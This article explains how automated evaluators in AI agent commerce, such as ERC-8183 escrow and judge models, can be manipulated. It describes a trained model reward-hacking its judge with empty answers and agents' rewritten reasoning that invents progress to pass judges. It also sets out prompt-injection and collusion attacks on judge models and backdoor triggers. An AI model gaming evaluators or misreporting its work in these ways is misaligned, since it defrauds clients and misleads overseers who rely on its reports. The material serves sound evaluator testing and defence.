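# Manipulation of the automated evaluators that AI agents rely on

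## What an automated evaluator decides and how its verdict moves money

An automated evaluator is a program that checks a piece of work against agreed terms and returns a verdict. AI agents (software built on language models that plans and carries out tasks with little human supervision) have begun to buy work from one another, and in some of these trades the verdict determines whether the seller gets paid. Many evaluators also rely on a language model, which has to read whatever the seller submits, and this gives the seller a chance to influence the verdict. Manipulating an evaluator means obtaining a verdict that the work does not deserve. A seller might plant text in the work that the model treats as an instruction (a *prompt injection*), or bribe whoever runs the evaluator.

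### One job and three parties

Suppose an agent that buys for an electronics retailer offers 1,000 USDC for a report on the German market for home batteries. USDC is a digital token that its issuer backs with dollars, so the price is about $1,000. The buying agent is the *client*. A second agent, the *provider*, belongs to another company. It takes the job and writes the report, which is the *deliverable*. Neither side has much reason to trust the other. If the client pays first, the provider can send a worthless report, and if the provider delivers first, the client can read the report and keep the money. So they bring in an *evaluator* and agree to settle by its verdict.

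They also need an *acceptance condition*, an agreed statement of the requirements the report must meet. For example, the report might have to cover the ten largest sellers, give a sourced 2025 sales figure for each, and explain where prices are heading.

The evaluator here uses a *judge model*, a language model that grades work. Its operator gives it the task, the deliverable and a *rubric*, a written scale of what earns which score. The model returns a score, and ordinary code turns that score into a yes or a no. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a small version of this for *SoK*, a survey of the infrastructure for agent commerce. They gave 14 models the same rubric and 120 chatbot answers that people had already rated for helpfulness from zero to four, and counted any score of three or more as approval.

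Sun and colleagues call a task *objective* if a program can check its acceptance condition, and *subjective* if acceptance takes judgment. Sorting a list is objective because a few lines of code can confirm that the output is in order and contains exactly the items of the input. The battery report is mostly subjective. A program can count the ten sellers and test whether the links to the sources open, but it can't assess the quality of the price analysis, which is why the client wanted a judge model.

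Meanwhile, the 1,000 USDC sits in *escrow*, locked until a stated condition releases or refunds it. In the systems below, a *smart contract* holds the money. This is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together) that takes in tokens and pays them out by coded rules. The contract stores a short reference to the report instead of the report itself. The reference is typically a *content hash*, a fixed-length string that a standard formula computes from the file. Changing even one comma in the report changes the hash, so anyone with the file can confirm that it is the one the provider submitted. The hash doesn't show whether the report's sales figures are true.

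Most standards for agent payments don't include a verdict on the work. CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* reviews them one by one. For example, x402 moves money over ordinary web requests and Google's AP2 proves what an agent had permission to spend, but neither checks whether the work arrived.

### ERC-8183, state by state

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is meant to fill that gap. It specifies a small escrow contract in which every job is in one of six states: Open, Funded, Submitted, Completed, Rejected or Expired. The table shows every move the specification allows, using the battery report as an example.

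| From | Who can move the job | To | What happens to the 1,000 USDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Client, by paying in | Funded | Goes from the client into the contract |
| Open | Client, by rejecting | Rejected | Never leaves the client |
| Funded | Provider, by submitting | Submitted | Stays in the contract |
| Funded | Evaluator, by rejecting | Rejected | Returns to the client |
| Funded | Anyone, after the expiry time | Expired | Returns to the client |
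| Submitted | Evaluator, by approving | Completed | Goes to the provider, less fees |
| Submitted | Evaluator, by rejecting | Rejected | Returns to the client |
| Submitted | Anyone, after the expiry time | Expired | Returns to the client |

Of the eight moves, exactly one pays the provider, and only the evaluator can make it.

The client opens the job with a written brief, an expiry time and the blockchain address of the evaluator. It can choose the provider later, but it must name the evaluator at the start, and the specification has no step for replacing the evaluator afterwards. Once the price is set and the client has paid in, the job becomes Funded and the client can no longer cancel it on its own. Crapis and colleagues chose this rule to protect a provider who has started work. The provider then writes the report and submits a reference to it, and the job becomes Submitted.

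From that point the client cannot release the money either, even if it is pleased with the report. A participant in *ERC-8183*, the draft's discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, asked why not, since most jobs will end without a dispute. The reply was that the client can do so if it is also the evaluator. The specification lets the client name itself as evaluator, which suits buyers the provider already trusts but gives everyone else little protection. The evaluator can also be another smart contract that runs its own check. The escrow contract identifies the evaluator only by an address, so a judge model, a person, or a company's server could be behind it.

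Completed, Rejected and Expired are final states. According to the specification's security notes, there is "No dispute resolution or arbitration", and a malicious evaluator can approve or reject jobs as it likes. Developers who want an appeals process have to build it around the contract. A provider also can't retry a rejected job. Under the current draft, the client would have to open and fund a new one. One participant in the forum thread objected that a provider might need only a minor revision to pass, and proposed letting a job move from Rejected back to Funded.

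Expiry favours the client because anyone can trigger the refund after the deadline, even if a finished report has been waiting in the Submitted state for a week. The evaluator can approve a job, reject it or do nothing, but it has no way to record that it cannot assess the job. If it does nothing, the provider loses as much money as it would from a rejection.

The approval function in the reference code, the sample implementation that comes with the specification, checks that the job is in the Submitted state but does not check the time, so a late approval still pays if nobody has claimed the refund yet. When Sun and colleagues ran the unmodified escrow on a local test blockchain, late approvals paid out in eight of 12 cases. After the deadline, a provider with a slow evaluator is therefore paid only if the approval is processed before a refund claim.

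That code also differs from the specification in how it handles the price, so anyone who plans to deploy it has reason to compare the two. The specification lets either side set the price and requires the client to state the amount it expects to pay, which guards against a last-second change. The sample code lets only the provider set the price and omits this check.

### Who receives what

The specification mentions one optional fee, for the platform, which the contract deducts only when a job completes. The reference code adds a second one for the evaluator on the same terms. With a platform fee of 1% and an evaluator fee of 2%, approval of the battery report splits the money like this:

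- platform: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 USDC
- evaluator: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 USDC
- provider: 1,000 − 10 − 20 = 970 USDC

| Outcome | Client receives | Provider receives | Evaluator receives | Platform receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 0 | 970 | 20 | 10 |
| Rejected | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expired | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under these terms, an evaluator earns 20 USDC if it approves the report and nothing if it rejects it, regardless of how carefully it read the report, which gives it an incentive to approve.

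The reference code looks up both fee rates at approval, and the contract's administrator can change them at any time, up to a combined 100%. So the 970 in the table is what the provider gets if the rates don't change between funding and verdict.

### Three ways the verdict can fail

Suppose the provider invented the sales figures for four of the ten sellers. The judge model gives the report top marks, and the evaluator approves it. This is a *wrongful approval*, a verdict accepting work that does not meet the acceptance condition. The client has paid 1,000 USDC for a report it cannot use, and the other three parties have made money.

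Now suppose the report is sound, but the evaluator rejects it and the contract refunds the client. This is a *wrongful refusal by rejection*. The provider loses whatever it spent producing the report. If the client has already received the file, it has both the report and its 1,000 USDC.

In the third case the report is again sound, but the evaluator gives no verdict before someone claims the refund. The provider loses just as much through this *wrongful refusal by silence*, but there is no decision for anyone to question. The cause may be innocent, such as a server outage or output from the judge model that the surrounding code cannot parse. The evaluator may also be stalling on purpose, perhaps in league with the client. ERC-8183 also lets the client attach a *hook*, an extra contract that runs before and after most steps, and if the hook fails, it blocks even a willing evaluator's approval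 until the job expires.

The experiment with the 120 rated answers gives some idea of how often judge models go wrong when nobody is trying to fool them. People had rated 48 of the answers at three or above and 72 below that. Qwen3.5 2B, the smallest of three related models, approved 57 of the 72 weaker answers and withheld approval from only four of the 48 good ones. The larger Qwen3.5 9B was stricter, approving 19 of the weaker answers but withholding approval from 19 of the good ones. These rates would not carry over to a real marketplace, because the sample contained as many terrible answers as excellent ones and a helpfulness rating of three is a rougher standard than a written acceptance condition.

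The model GLM-5.3 produced no usable decision on 39 of the 120 answers. In 38 of those cases, it reached its limit of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before giving a valid score. The limit covered both its reasoning and its answer. A provider whose evaluator ran that configuration would have lost about a third of its jobs to expiry, whatever the quality of the work.

Sun and colleagues then passed every judgment, including the combined votes of two small panels of models, through a real ERC-8183 escrow contract. Of the 1,920 jobs, the contract paid out on 952, refunded 736 after a rejection and refunded 232 at expiry. Next they relaxed the formatting rule for extracting a score from a model's output and settled the same jobs again without changing the outputs. This turned 67 of the expiry refunds into payments and 24 into rejections. The 67 payments sent money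 to the provider instead of the client, 27 of them for answers that people had rated good and 40 for answers they had rated below the bar. The 24 rejections changed nobody's balance, since the client gets a refund either way. The contract followed the decision it received in every case.

The same holds when the decision is plainly wrong. In a separate test, the researchers set tasks with one checkable right answer and left the verdict to whoever controlled the evaluator's address. The escrow paid for all 12 nonconforming submissions and only eight of the 16 conforming ones. The researchers had built these cases to include wrong and missing verdicts, so the counts show that the contract permits such outcomes but don't measure how often they occur.

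### The older protocol from Virtuals, and how much anyone uses either

ERC-8183 grew out of a system that was already running. Virtuals Protocol, a platform on the blockchain Base where people create AI agents and trade shares in them, built the Agent Commerce Protocol, or ACP. Eren (2025) was describing it in July 2025, seven months before the ERC-8183 draft appeared. Delphi Digital divides an ACP job into four phases:

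1. *Request*: one agent proposes a task, and the two sides verify each other cryptographically.
2. *Negotiation*: they fix the pay, the timeline and the criteria for success, and record these on the blockchain as a Proof of Agreement.
3. *Transaction*: a smart contract holds the payment in escrow.
4. *Evaluation*: an evaluator agent assesses whether the provider delivered what it promised.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce, instead start the phases at negotiation and count settlement, the release or return of the money, as a separate fourth phase. Under either count, the second half of the process is close to ERC-8183. The first half differs, because ACP has the two sides sign their terms, while an ERC-8183 job carries a free-text brief and leaves the bargaining to the parties. ACP as Virtuals runs it is also less strict about the evaluator,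 which is optional according to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. They also report that every ACP job settles through one shared escrow contract. If a job has an evaluator, the provider receives the budget minus a platform fee and an evaluator fee, as in the example above.

It is hard to tell how much work passes through ACP. Virtuals reports 1.77 million completed jobs and $470 million of what it calls agent GDP by February 2026. Vaughn (2026), in *The Machine as Buyer*, points out that these are the company's own numbers and that it has not shown what the jobs consisted of. SalesTechStar's *Virtuals Protocol Launches First Revenue Network to Expand Agent-to-Agent AI Commerce* describes a Virtuals scheme that distributes up to $1 million a month to agents that sell services through ACP, which gives some of them a good reason to buy from themselves. And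 since the evaluator is optional, the number of completed jobs is a poor guide to how many were evaluated. ACP clearly has traffic, but the share made up of real purchases with a real check could be large or tiny.

ERC-8183 is at an earlier stage, and Ethereum's standards site still listed it as a draft in late November 2026. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that two larger chains have adopted it, first BNB Chain, whose developer kit adds the dispute procedure that the standard lacks, and then World Chain. Smaller teams have built on it too. In the *ERC-8183* thread, the developer of a payment wallet for agents described a deployment on Base that had handled real money since April 2026, while another implementer was still on a test network and preparing for an outside audit. These examples do not show the volume of transactions. Rival designs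 are still appearing. *VCAP* (Stone, 2026), a draft from September, proposes a settlement standard in which automatic verification of the deliverable releases or refunds the escrow.

One builder in the *ERC-8183* thread, who had run a similar system since December 2025 with an AI coordinator as evaluator, wrote that the evaluator is "where the real complexity lives." Other participants complained that the draft is ordinary escrow with nothing specific to agents. They are right about the contract, which would work the same way for two humans and a referee. The new part is the use of a judge model as the referee, and ERC-8183 leaves that model's design entirely to whoever sets up the job.

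### Verdicts outside paid jobs

Agents depend on automated verdicts even where no escrow is involved. A software team may let a model review each change a coding agent proposes, and merge the changes that pass. A prediction market, where people bet on events, needs someone or something to rule on what happened before it can pay the winners. Developers who benchmark agents often leave the grading to a judge model, and the scores influence which agent a customer buys.

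The three failures occur in all of these, but the consequences of getting no usable verdict depend on the designers' rule for that case. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated business software, treats an invalid answer from the judge model as a fault in the test setup and drops the task from the score, so the agent under test loses nothing. Under ERC-8183, the same invalid answer would cost the provider of the battery report 970 USDC if nobody repaired it in time.

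## Listing everyone who can influence the verdict

The battery job will keep the evaluator it starts with, so any check on who could influence the verdict has to happen before the job is created. The provider is the obvious party to check, but the verdict also depends on web pages, a model, a server, a signing key and contract code, all controlled by different people.

### Drawing the map

The simplest way to find everyone who can influence the verdict is to start at the payment and work backwards. The contract releases the 1,000 USDC when it receives an approval from the evaluator's address. That approval must be signed with a private key stored on a server. Code on the server signs it if the judge model's score is high enough, and the score depends on the model, the rubric, the report and whatever the model looked up. Each of these goes on the list, along with anything that could stop an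 approval from arriving.

For every item, the person setting up the evaluator then writes down:

1. who can change it, including anyone who would have to break in first
2. what each of them would gain from an approval, a rejection or silence
3. what record a change would leave, and who controls that record

After that, the rows are worth comparing. A name that appears twice needs a closer look, and so do two names that might belong to one owner. Rows where somebody stands to gain a lot and leaves no independent record need fixing before any money goes in.

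The threat model in Sun and colleagues is a good source of candidates. In it, the client, the provider, the evaluator, the registry operator and the relayer who passes on signed messages may each cheat, collude or pose as several parties. Honest evaluators belong on the list too, because a counterparty's wording can change a model's judgment while the facts stay the same, and evaluators that share a model or a source can make the same mistake.

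### Seven channels, from the report to the payment

The provider writes the *submitted work*, and anyone it quotes contributes indirectly. A sentence copied from a battery seller's website, for example, reaches the judge model with the rest of the report. Planted text could earn the provider 970 USDC for a worthless report, though how often that works would have to be tested. The planted text stays in the file, but the contract stores only the file's hash, so the evidence survives only if somebody keeps a copy of the file.

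The *reference material* starts with the client's brief. A client that wants an excuse to refuse can write a vague one, although it stays on the blockchain for everyone to read. The judge model may also look up sales figures on the web, in which case whoever edits those pages can influence the verdict. A provider that invented its figures could publish them on its own site and cite it. Someone can edit a web page and change it back within hours, so the evaluator needs to save what it read.

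The developer, anyone who trains the model further and anyone whose text ends up in the training set can influence the *model and its training data*. Mao and colleagues warn that a poisoned trading agent can behave normally on most inputs and misbehave only when it meets a trigger. A judge model with the same flaw might approve any report that contains a certain phrase, and a test set without the phrase would not reveal the flaw. Planting such a trigger makes little sense for one battery report, but it could help the attacker on every job that a popular judge model handles. Memory is easier to corrupt. If the evaluator keeps notes from one job to the next, a provider could use a small early job to plant a false lesson that helps the provider on a large later one.

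Whoever controls the evaluator's *machine* can bypass the model. The operator, the hosting company or an intruder with access to the signing key can send an approval directly, and the contract cannot distinguish it from a verdict the model produced. The provider can do the same if the evaluator runs code that comes with the deliverable. The only trace may be a verdict with no matching entry in the server's logs, which the operator can edit.

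Under ERC-8183, the client chooses the evaluator. But a client that wants a stranger as evaluator will probably consult a ranking, so anyone who can affect the ranking can influence the choice. The specification recommends reputation or staking for high-value jobs and points to ERC-8004, a companion draft that sets up public registries of agents and reviews. Xiong and colleagues studied those registries on three blockchains up to May 2026 and flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated false identities.

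On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets then went inactive. At the median cost of $0.0027 per review, all 800 reviews would have cost about $2. A long record of honest reviews does not protect an agent, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. These reviews were of agents in general, but an evaluator in the same registry would be scored the same way.

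The *pay* channel includes more than the official fee. The administrator sets that fee, and paying it creates a public event. The provider or the client can also reward the evaluator privately. A provider might send money from an address that nobody connects with it. A client that orders many reports can reward a harsh evaluator with more work, which involves no suspicious transfer.

Finally, several parties can intervene on the *path from verdict to payment*. The client picks the hook, the extra contract that can block an approval, from a list the administrator approves. If the hook behaved normally until the evaluator tried to approve the work, and then failed every time, the 1,000 USDC would return to the client at expiry. Removing the hook from the list later would not help, because the code checks the list only when the client creates the job.

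The specification also describes an optional forwarder, a contract that checks signed messages and passes them on. The escrow relies on the forwarder to identify the signer, so a flawed forwarder could present somebody else's message as the evaluator's approval. If a late approval and a refund claim are both pending after the deadline, whoever orders the transactions in a block can determine who gets the money.

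### The administrator of the escrow contract

The administrator has more power than anyone else on the map. The reference code of Crapis and colleagues is upgradeable, so the administrator can replace the program while users keep dealing with the same address. The upgrade function checks only that the caller holds the right role, with no waiting period and no need for anyone else's consent. New code could send the 1,000 USDC, and the money from every other open job, to any address without a verdict. The specification advises against hooks that can change in the middle of a job, but its own sample escrow can also change mid-job.

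The administrator can also divert the provider's payment less visibly, by changing the fees. If the client has funded a job with 1,000 USDC and the evaluator's fee is 2%, the administrator can raise the platform fee to 98% and direct it to a new address in the same call. When an honest evaluator then approves an honest report, that address receives 980 USDC, the evaluator 20 and the provider nothing. The contract emits no event when the rate changes, so software that listens for events would miss the change, although the transaction stays on the blockchain.

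The account that initialises the contract starts with both powers. Before funding or accepting a job, both sides can look up who holds them now. It is much riskier for a single private key to hold them than a contract that makes the administrator wait a week before any change takes effect.

### Attacks on the evaluator itself

Mao and colleagues' April 2026 survey sets out four ways to corrupt an evaluator in systems like ACP and ERC-8183:

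- *Bribery*: the provider pays the evaluator privately to approve a fraudulent deliverable.
- *False identities*: an attacker registers many evaluators in order to influence the pool from which a system selects one.
- *Provider and evaluator in one*: the same party controls both roles and manipulates the outcome.
- *Substitution*: an attacker sees a transaction that is about to assign an evaluator and gets its own in first, so that a malicious evaluator takes the job.

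The survey calls this class of attack "Collusion-to-Escrow" and lists it among three that are "more speculative" because few works support them directly. The direct support for this one is the ACP documentation and the ERC-8183 draft, which show that an evaluator has the power to misbehave but don't report that any evaluator did. A later passage applies "speculative" only to the other two classes and describes collusion as slow to do damage and often hard to detect.

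Substituting the evaluator requires a separate assignment step. The plain ERC-8183 contract doesn't have one, because the client names the evaluator in the transaction that creates the job. A marketplace that adds its own assignment step could make substitution possible.

### One actor behind two addresses

A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread described what would happen if the provider secretly ran the evaluator. The job would pass through every state to Completed and the escrow would pay the provider, but the client would get nothing of value. The record would look normal because no event on the blockchain would show that anyone was harmed. The specification recommends counting a completed job in the provider's favour, so the fraud could improve the provider's reputation.

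ERC-8183 makes this easier because it lets the client name the evaluator before choosing a provider. The company behind the evaluator can then see the open job and bid for it under another address.

The same participant raised the reverse case, in which the client names itself as evaluator, as the specification allows. An honest provider delivers the battery report. The client reads it, rejects it and takes back its 1,000 USDC, and the provider has no recourse. The provider can see this risk in advance because both roles show the same address, unless the client names a second address of its own as evaluator.

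The reference code lets a single address serve as both provider and evaluator, although one line of code could prevent this. In the discussion of *ERC-8210*, a draft standard for compensating the victims of failed agent jobs, one implementer reports that their escrow rejects funding unless the client, provider and evaluator all have different addresses. This stops careless cheats, but anyone can create a second address for free. An address is a number computed from a private key and contains no information about the key's owner, so the contract cannot detect when two addresses have the same owner. Assigning evaluators at random would make the provider's scheme depend on luck, but the contract still could not detect common ownership.

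People outside the contract can look for signs that two addresses have the same owner. Participants in the *ERC-8210* discussion mention shared funding, similar timing, direct dealings between the addresses, ownership records and similar habits, such as offering similar transaction fees. They propose a standard query that takes two addresses and returns a yes or no on independence, a confidence level and the evidence. Zero confidence means the service answering the query has no data, and whoever sent the query must then ignore the yes or no. They argue that treating missing data as a bad sign would penalise honest newcomers, who have no history, while fraudsters could manufacture one.

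Such a query can find a link, but it can't rule one out, because a careful owner could fund two wallets from unrelated sources and never let them interact.

### What the attacks would pay

Suppose a sound battery report costs the provider 300 USDC to produce and a worthless one costs nothing. With the same fees as before, an honest provider makes 970 − 300 = 670 USDC. The table compares this with the four attacks from the survey and two ways for the client to cheat.

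| Attack | Attacker's result | Result without the attack | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider bribes the evaluator with 100 | 970 − 100 = 870 | 670 | Client: 1,000 |
| Provider runs 30 of the 100 evaluators in a pool | 0.3 × 990 + 0.7 × 670 = 766 on average | 670 | Client: 1,000 in three jobs out of ten |
| Provider is also the evaluator | 970 + 20 = 990 | 670 | Client: 1,000 |
| Provider substitutes its own evaluator, paying 5 to go first | 990 − 5 = 985 | 670 | Client: 1,000 |
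| Client is also the evaluator and rejects a sound report | A sound report for nothing | A sound report for 980 | Provider: 300 |
| Client bribes the evaluator with 50 to reject a sound report | A sound report for 50 | A sound report for 1,000 | Provider: 300 |

The provider earns more by cheating than by honest work as long as the bribe is below 300 USDC. The evaluator gets nothing for rejecting the worthless report, so even a tiny bribe leaves it better off unless it has a bond or a reputation to lose. A client who wants a sound report rejected has to offer more than 20 USDC, because the evaluator gives up its approval fee by rejecting it.

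The figure for false identities, 766, depends on the attacker knowing who the evaluator is before it submits its work. If it submitted a worthless report every time, it would make only 0.3 × 990 = 297 USDC on average, far less than by honest work. But in one implementation described in the ERC-8183 thread, the system assigns the evaluator when the client funds the job, before the provider submits anything. A provider can then cheat when the evaluator is its own and do honest work otherwise. The figure also holds only if every identity has an equal chance of being chosen and costs nothing to register. That implementation weights the draw by stake, so extra identities don't help an attacker unless it also stakes more money.

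### Documented incidents

Neither the survey nor the two forum threads document a case in which an AI evaluator colluded with one side and the other side lost money. The forum participants present their cases as possible attacks. The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because the records would look ordinary even if a provider secretly ran its own evaluator.

The closest match with real code also describes a hypothetical attack. *Score manipulation through validator collusion drains funds*, an entry in a CodeHawks contest for finding flaws in smart contracts, concerns Swan, a project by Dria. In Swan's code, "generators" produce answers and "validators" score them, and anyone can register as a validator by staking tokens. The code ignores scores more than one standard deviation (a measure of spread) from the mean. This is meant to remove outliers, but someone who runs three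 validators can make an honest fourth one the outlier. If the three score a good answer at 10, 15 and 20 and the honest validator gives it 90, the mean is 33.75 and the standard deviation is about 32.7. The code then keeps scores between about 1 and 66 and drops the 90.

The entry puts the attacker's profit at 250 USDC per task: 100 for its own bad answer and 50 for each of its three validators. Three honest validators would have earned the same 150, so the collusion adds only 100. The contest's judge accepted the finding at medium severity but filed it under unbounded score values instead of collusion.

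Real incidents come from prediction markets, which involved no AI judge but could be influenced in some of the same ways. The betting site Polymarket settles bets on the war in Ukraine using a map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. In November 2025, the institute confirmed that it had removed an unauthorised edit to the map showing a Russian advance in the city of Myrnohrad (ISW, 2025). According to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout*, a market with more than $1.3 million in trading volume paid out based on the edit.

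ISW did not say who made the edit or why, so the betting motive is inferred from the timing, which is itself unclear. ISW dates the edit to the night of 15 November, US Eastern time, while 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that it was on the map that morning. A timestamped copy of the map would have settled when the edit appeared.

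Someone may have tampered with a physical sensor in Paris in April 2026. The Daily Beast's *Odd Weather Forecast Investigated After Polymarket Spike* reports that temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle airport, which prediction markets used as official data, jumped on two evenings that month. One trader had bet $119 on a warm 15 April and made $21,398, according to NPR (2026). Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the weather service Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. When these stories appeared, investigators had not publicly established that anyone tampered with the sensor.

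The third incident concerns the evaluators themselves, who were people voting with tokens. Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to holders of a token called UMA. In March 2025, these holders settled a $7 million market by ruling that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with Donald Trump, although CoinDesk (2025) found no official agreement. Many users suspected a large holder of swaying the vote. ForkLog cites a journalist's report that one holder cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of all votes, through three accounts. That is well short of a majority, so even if the report is right, the result also depended on how others voted.

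### The completed map for the battery report

Suppose the client picks a small evaluation company from a public ranking. The company uses another firm's judge model, lets that model search the web and keeps the signing key on a rented server. The escrow runs the ERC-8183 reference code with an added forwarder. Several parties appear more than once in the finished map. For example, the client writes the brief and chooses the evaluator and the hook, and the administrator sets the evaluator's fee and can replace the entire contract.

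| Channel | Who can write to it | What they could gain | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted work | Provider; anyone the report quotes | Provider: 970 for a worthless report | Planted text, if someone keeps the file |
| Reference material | Client, through the brief; owners and editors of web pages | Provider: 970 if false figures pass; client: an excuse to reject and recover 1,000 | Brief stays on the blockchain; web pages only if the evaluator saved them |
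| Model, training data and memory | Model developer; evaluation company; earlier providers, through stored notes | A provider with a working trigger: 970 per job until someone notices | Model version and dated notes; almost nothing for a hidden trigger |
| Machine and signing key | Evaluation company; hosting company; intruders | 990 if they are also the provider | Verdict without a matching log entry, unless someone edits the logs |
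| Selection | Client; anyone who can buy reviews | Provider that owns the evaluator: 990; client that owns it: a free report | Evaluator's address; possibly shared funding |
| Pay | Administrator, through the fee; provider and client, privately | Evaluator: 20 for approving, plus any bribe | Public event for the fee; perhaps none for a bribe |
| Path to payment: hook, forwarder and transaction order | Client; author of the forwarder; whoever orders transactions | Client: 1,000 back despite an approval; provider: 970 without a genuine one | Failed, forged or reordered transactions |
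| Path to payment: administrator | Holder of the administrator roles | 1,000 from this job, plus the money in all other open jobs | Upgrade visible afterwards; no event for a fee change |

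## Testing whether a submission can sway the judge model

The provider of the battery report has at least one way to influence the evaluator, because the evaluator has to read the report. The evaluator's operator can measure how much influence this gives the provider before any money is at stake.

A language model receives the rubric, the client's brief and the report as one sequence of tokens, and it produces a verdict by predicting the tokens that follow. Developers train models to follow the operator's text and treat the rest as material to evaluate. This training makes a model less likely to follow an instruction in the report, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Some influence is legitimate, since a good price analysis should score higher than a bad one, but wording that raises the score without improving the work is a problem.

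Content hashes and signatures don't protect a judge model from manipulative submissions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* that the attacker is an authorised submitter and the manipulative text is what the provider sent, so the integrity check passes.

### Instructions planted in the work

The most direct method is prompt injection. A provider might add a note for the evaluator claiming that somebody has already verified the report, or format a passage to look like a message from the operator.

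Recent large models mostly resist the simple versions. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, took 300 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and added a note vouching for the wrong one. The judge models had to pick the better answer, under a rubric that told them to ignore any claims about grading. Of the verdicts that were right without the note, it reversed:

| Judge model | Right verdicts reversed |
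|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | 77.3% |

Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the note was included, which suggests that the model counted it against the answer. Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", cheaper systems that return probabilities without writing text. The note reversed between 0% and 49% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model. Mercury-Decide, the most easily swayed, was the third most accurate, so accuracy alone would have been a bad way to choose among them.

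Li and colleagues ran a much wider range of attacks on mostly older models. Their test system, RobustJudge, covers 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 models. Eight attacks use fixed templates and seven search for wording that works. The strongest was a template that combines several injection tricks. On translation tasks, it raised a poor answer's score in 94.6% of cases by more than any change in quality could explain. When the judge model chose between the poor answer and a good reference answer, it did not pick the reference 51.1% of the time.

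The 94.6% figure counts any unearned increase, however small. Across seven attacks on GPT-5, the score rose in 82.8% of cases, but the average gain was only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. If the battery report needs a seven to pass, a gain of that size won't help a report that deserves a three, but it will get one that deserves a six paid for. An operator therefore has to test whether attacks change the final pass-or-fail decision, and include work that falls just short of passing.

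The prompt template can matter as much as the model. The template is the fixed text into which the operator inserts each task and answer, and one that protects one model can expose another. One attack in RobustJudge makes it look as if the judge model has already finished its task. Against Mistral-7B, it succeeded in 37.5% of comparisons with a bare template and in 96.3% with the popular Arena-Hard template. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded in 6.7% with the bare template, never with Arena-Hard, and in 73.3% with a template from Google.

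Li and colleagues then looked for a better template by changing one component at a time and keeping the best version. The resulting template lowered Mistral's figure from 96.3% to 14.2%. It was less successful on OpenChat-3.5, the model they had used for the search, where the average over three attacks was 6.1%, compared with 2.1% for the Arena-Hard template they had started from, although the language pairs differed slightly.

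The type of work matters too. Attacked answers beat the reference in about 70% of comparisons for text summaries, but only around 30% for logic, mathematics and factual recall. These figures overstate the effect of the attacks because they include cases where the judge model would have preferred the poor answer anyway. Still, a market report is more like a summary than a maths problem, so the client probably faces the higher risk.

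### Empty cues

A judge model can also pass a submission that contains no solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run went wrong. A judge model was comparing a second model's answers with reference solutions, and the second model earned a reward for each answer marked correct. Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, but the judge model kept marking them correct.

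The researchers then gave judge models ten such cues as responses to five sets of questions. Some were just a punctuation mark or a blank space. None of the cues contained an answer, so every approval was wrong.

| Judge model | Average approval rate | Worst combination of cue and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
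| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

One plausible explanation is that the model works out the answer from the question and then credits the submission with it. Consistent with this, when Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the submission and the reference solution, Qwen2.5-72B's approval rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On more open questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five runs did not reliably solve the problem either. It lowered the average approval rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

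Retraining worked much better. The researchers generated 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong answers. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary training examples. The model almost never approved an empty cue, even one absent from its training data, and it agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. But the fix targets openers and symbols, and Zhao and colleagues leave other kinds of misleading cue to future work.

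A few lines of code could reject a blank file submitted as the battery report. A provider would be more likely to send a report with all the right headings and a confident description of its method, but no analysis. Zhao and colleagues did not test such a submission, and their questions had reference answers, which a market report doesn't have.

### False accounts of progress

Many evaluators read an agent's account of its work along with the result. The provider of the battery report might claim it checked every sales figure against company filings when it checked none.

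In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers at the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois isolated the effect of such claims. They collected 800 records of agents working on web tasks such as booking and shopping, each containing the agent's actions, screenshots and stated reasoning. They had a model rewrite only the reasoning, then gave both versions to nine judge models. Any change in verdict therefore had to come from the wording or from randomness.

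The test used five strategies for rewriting an agent's account of its work. Two change only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more methodical. The other three change the content by inventing progress, blaming a faulty website, or quietly redefining the task so that partial work seems to satisfy it. In one case, an agent had to book a hot spring stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. Given the original account, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the task as failed. The rewritten account claimed that the system had confirmed the right date, and Gemini marked the task as successful, even though the record still showed the wrong click.

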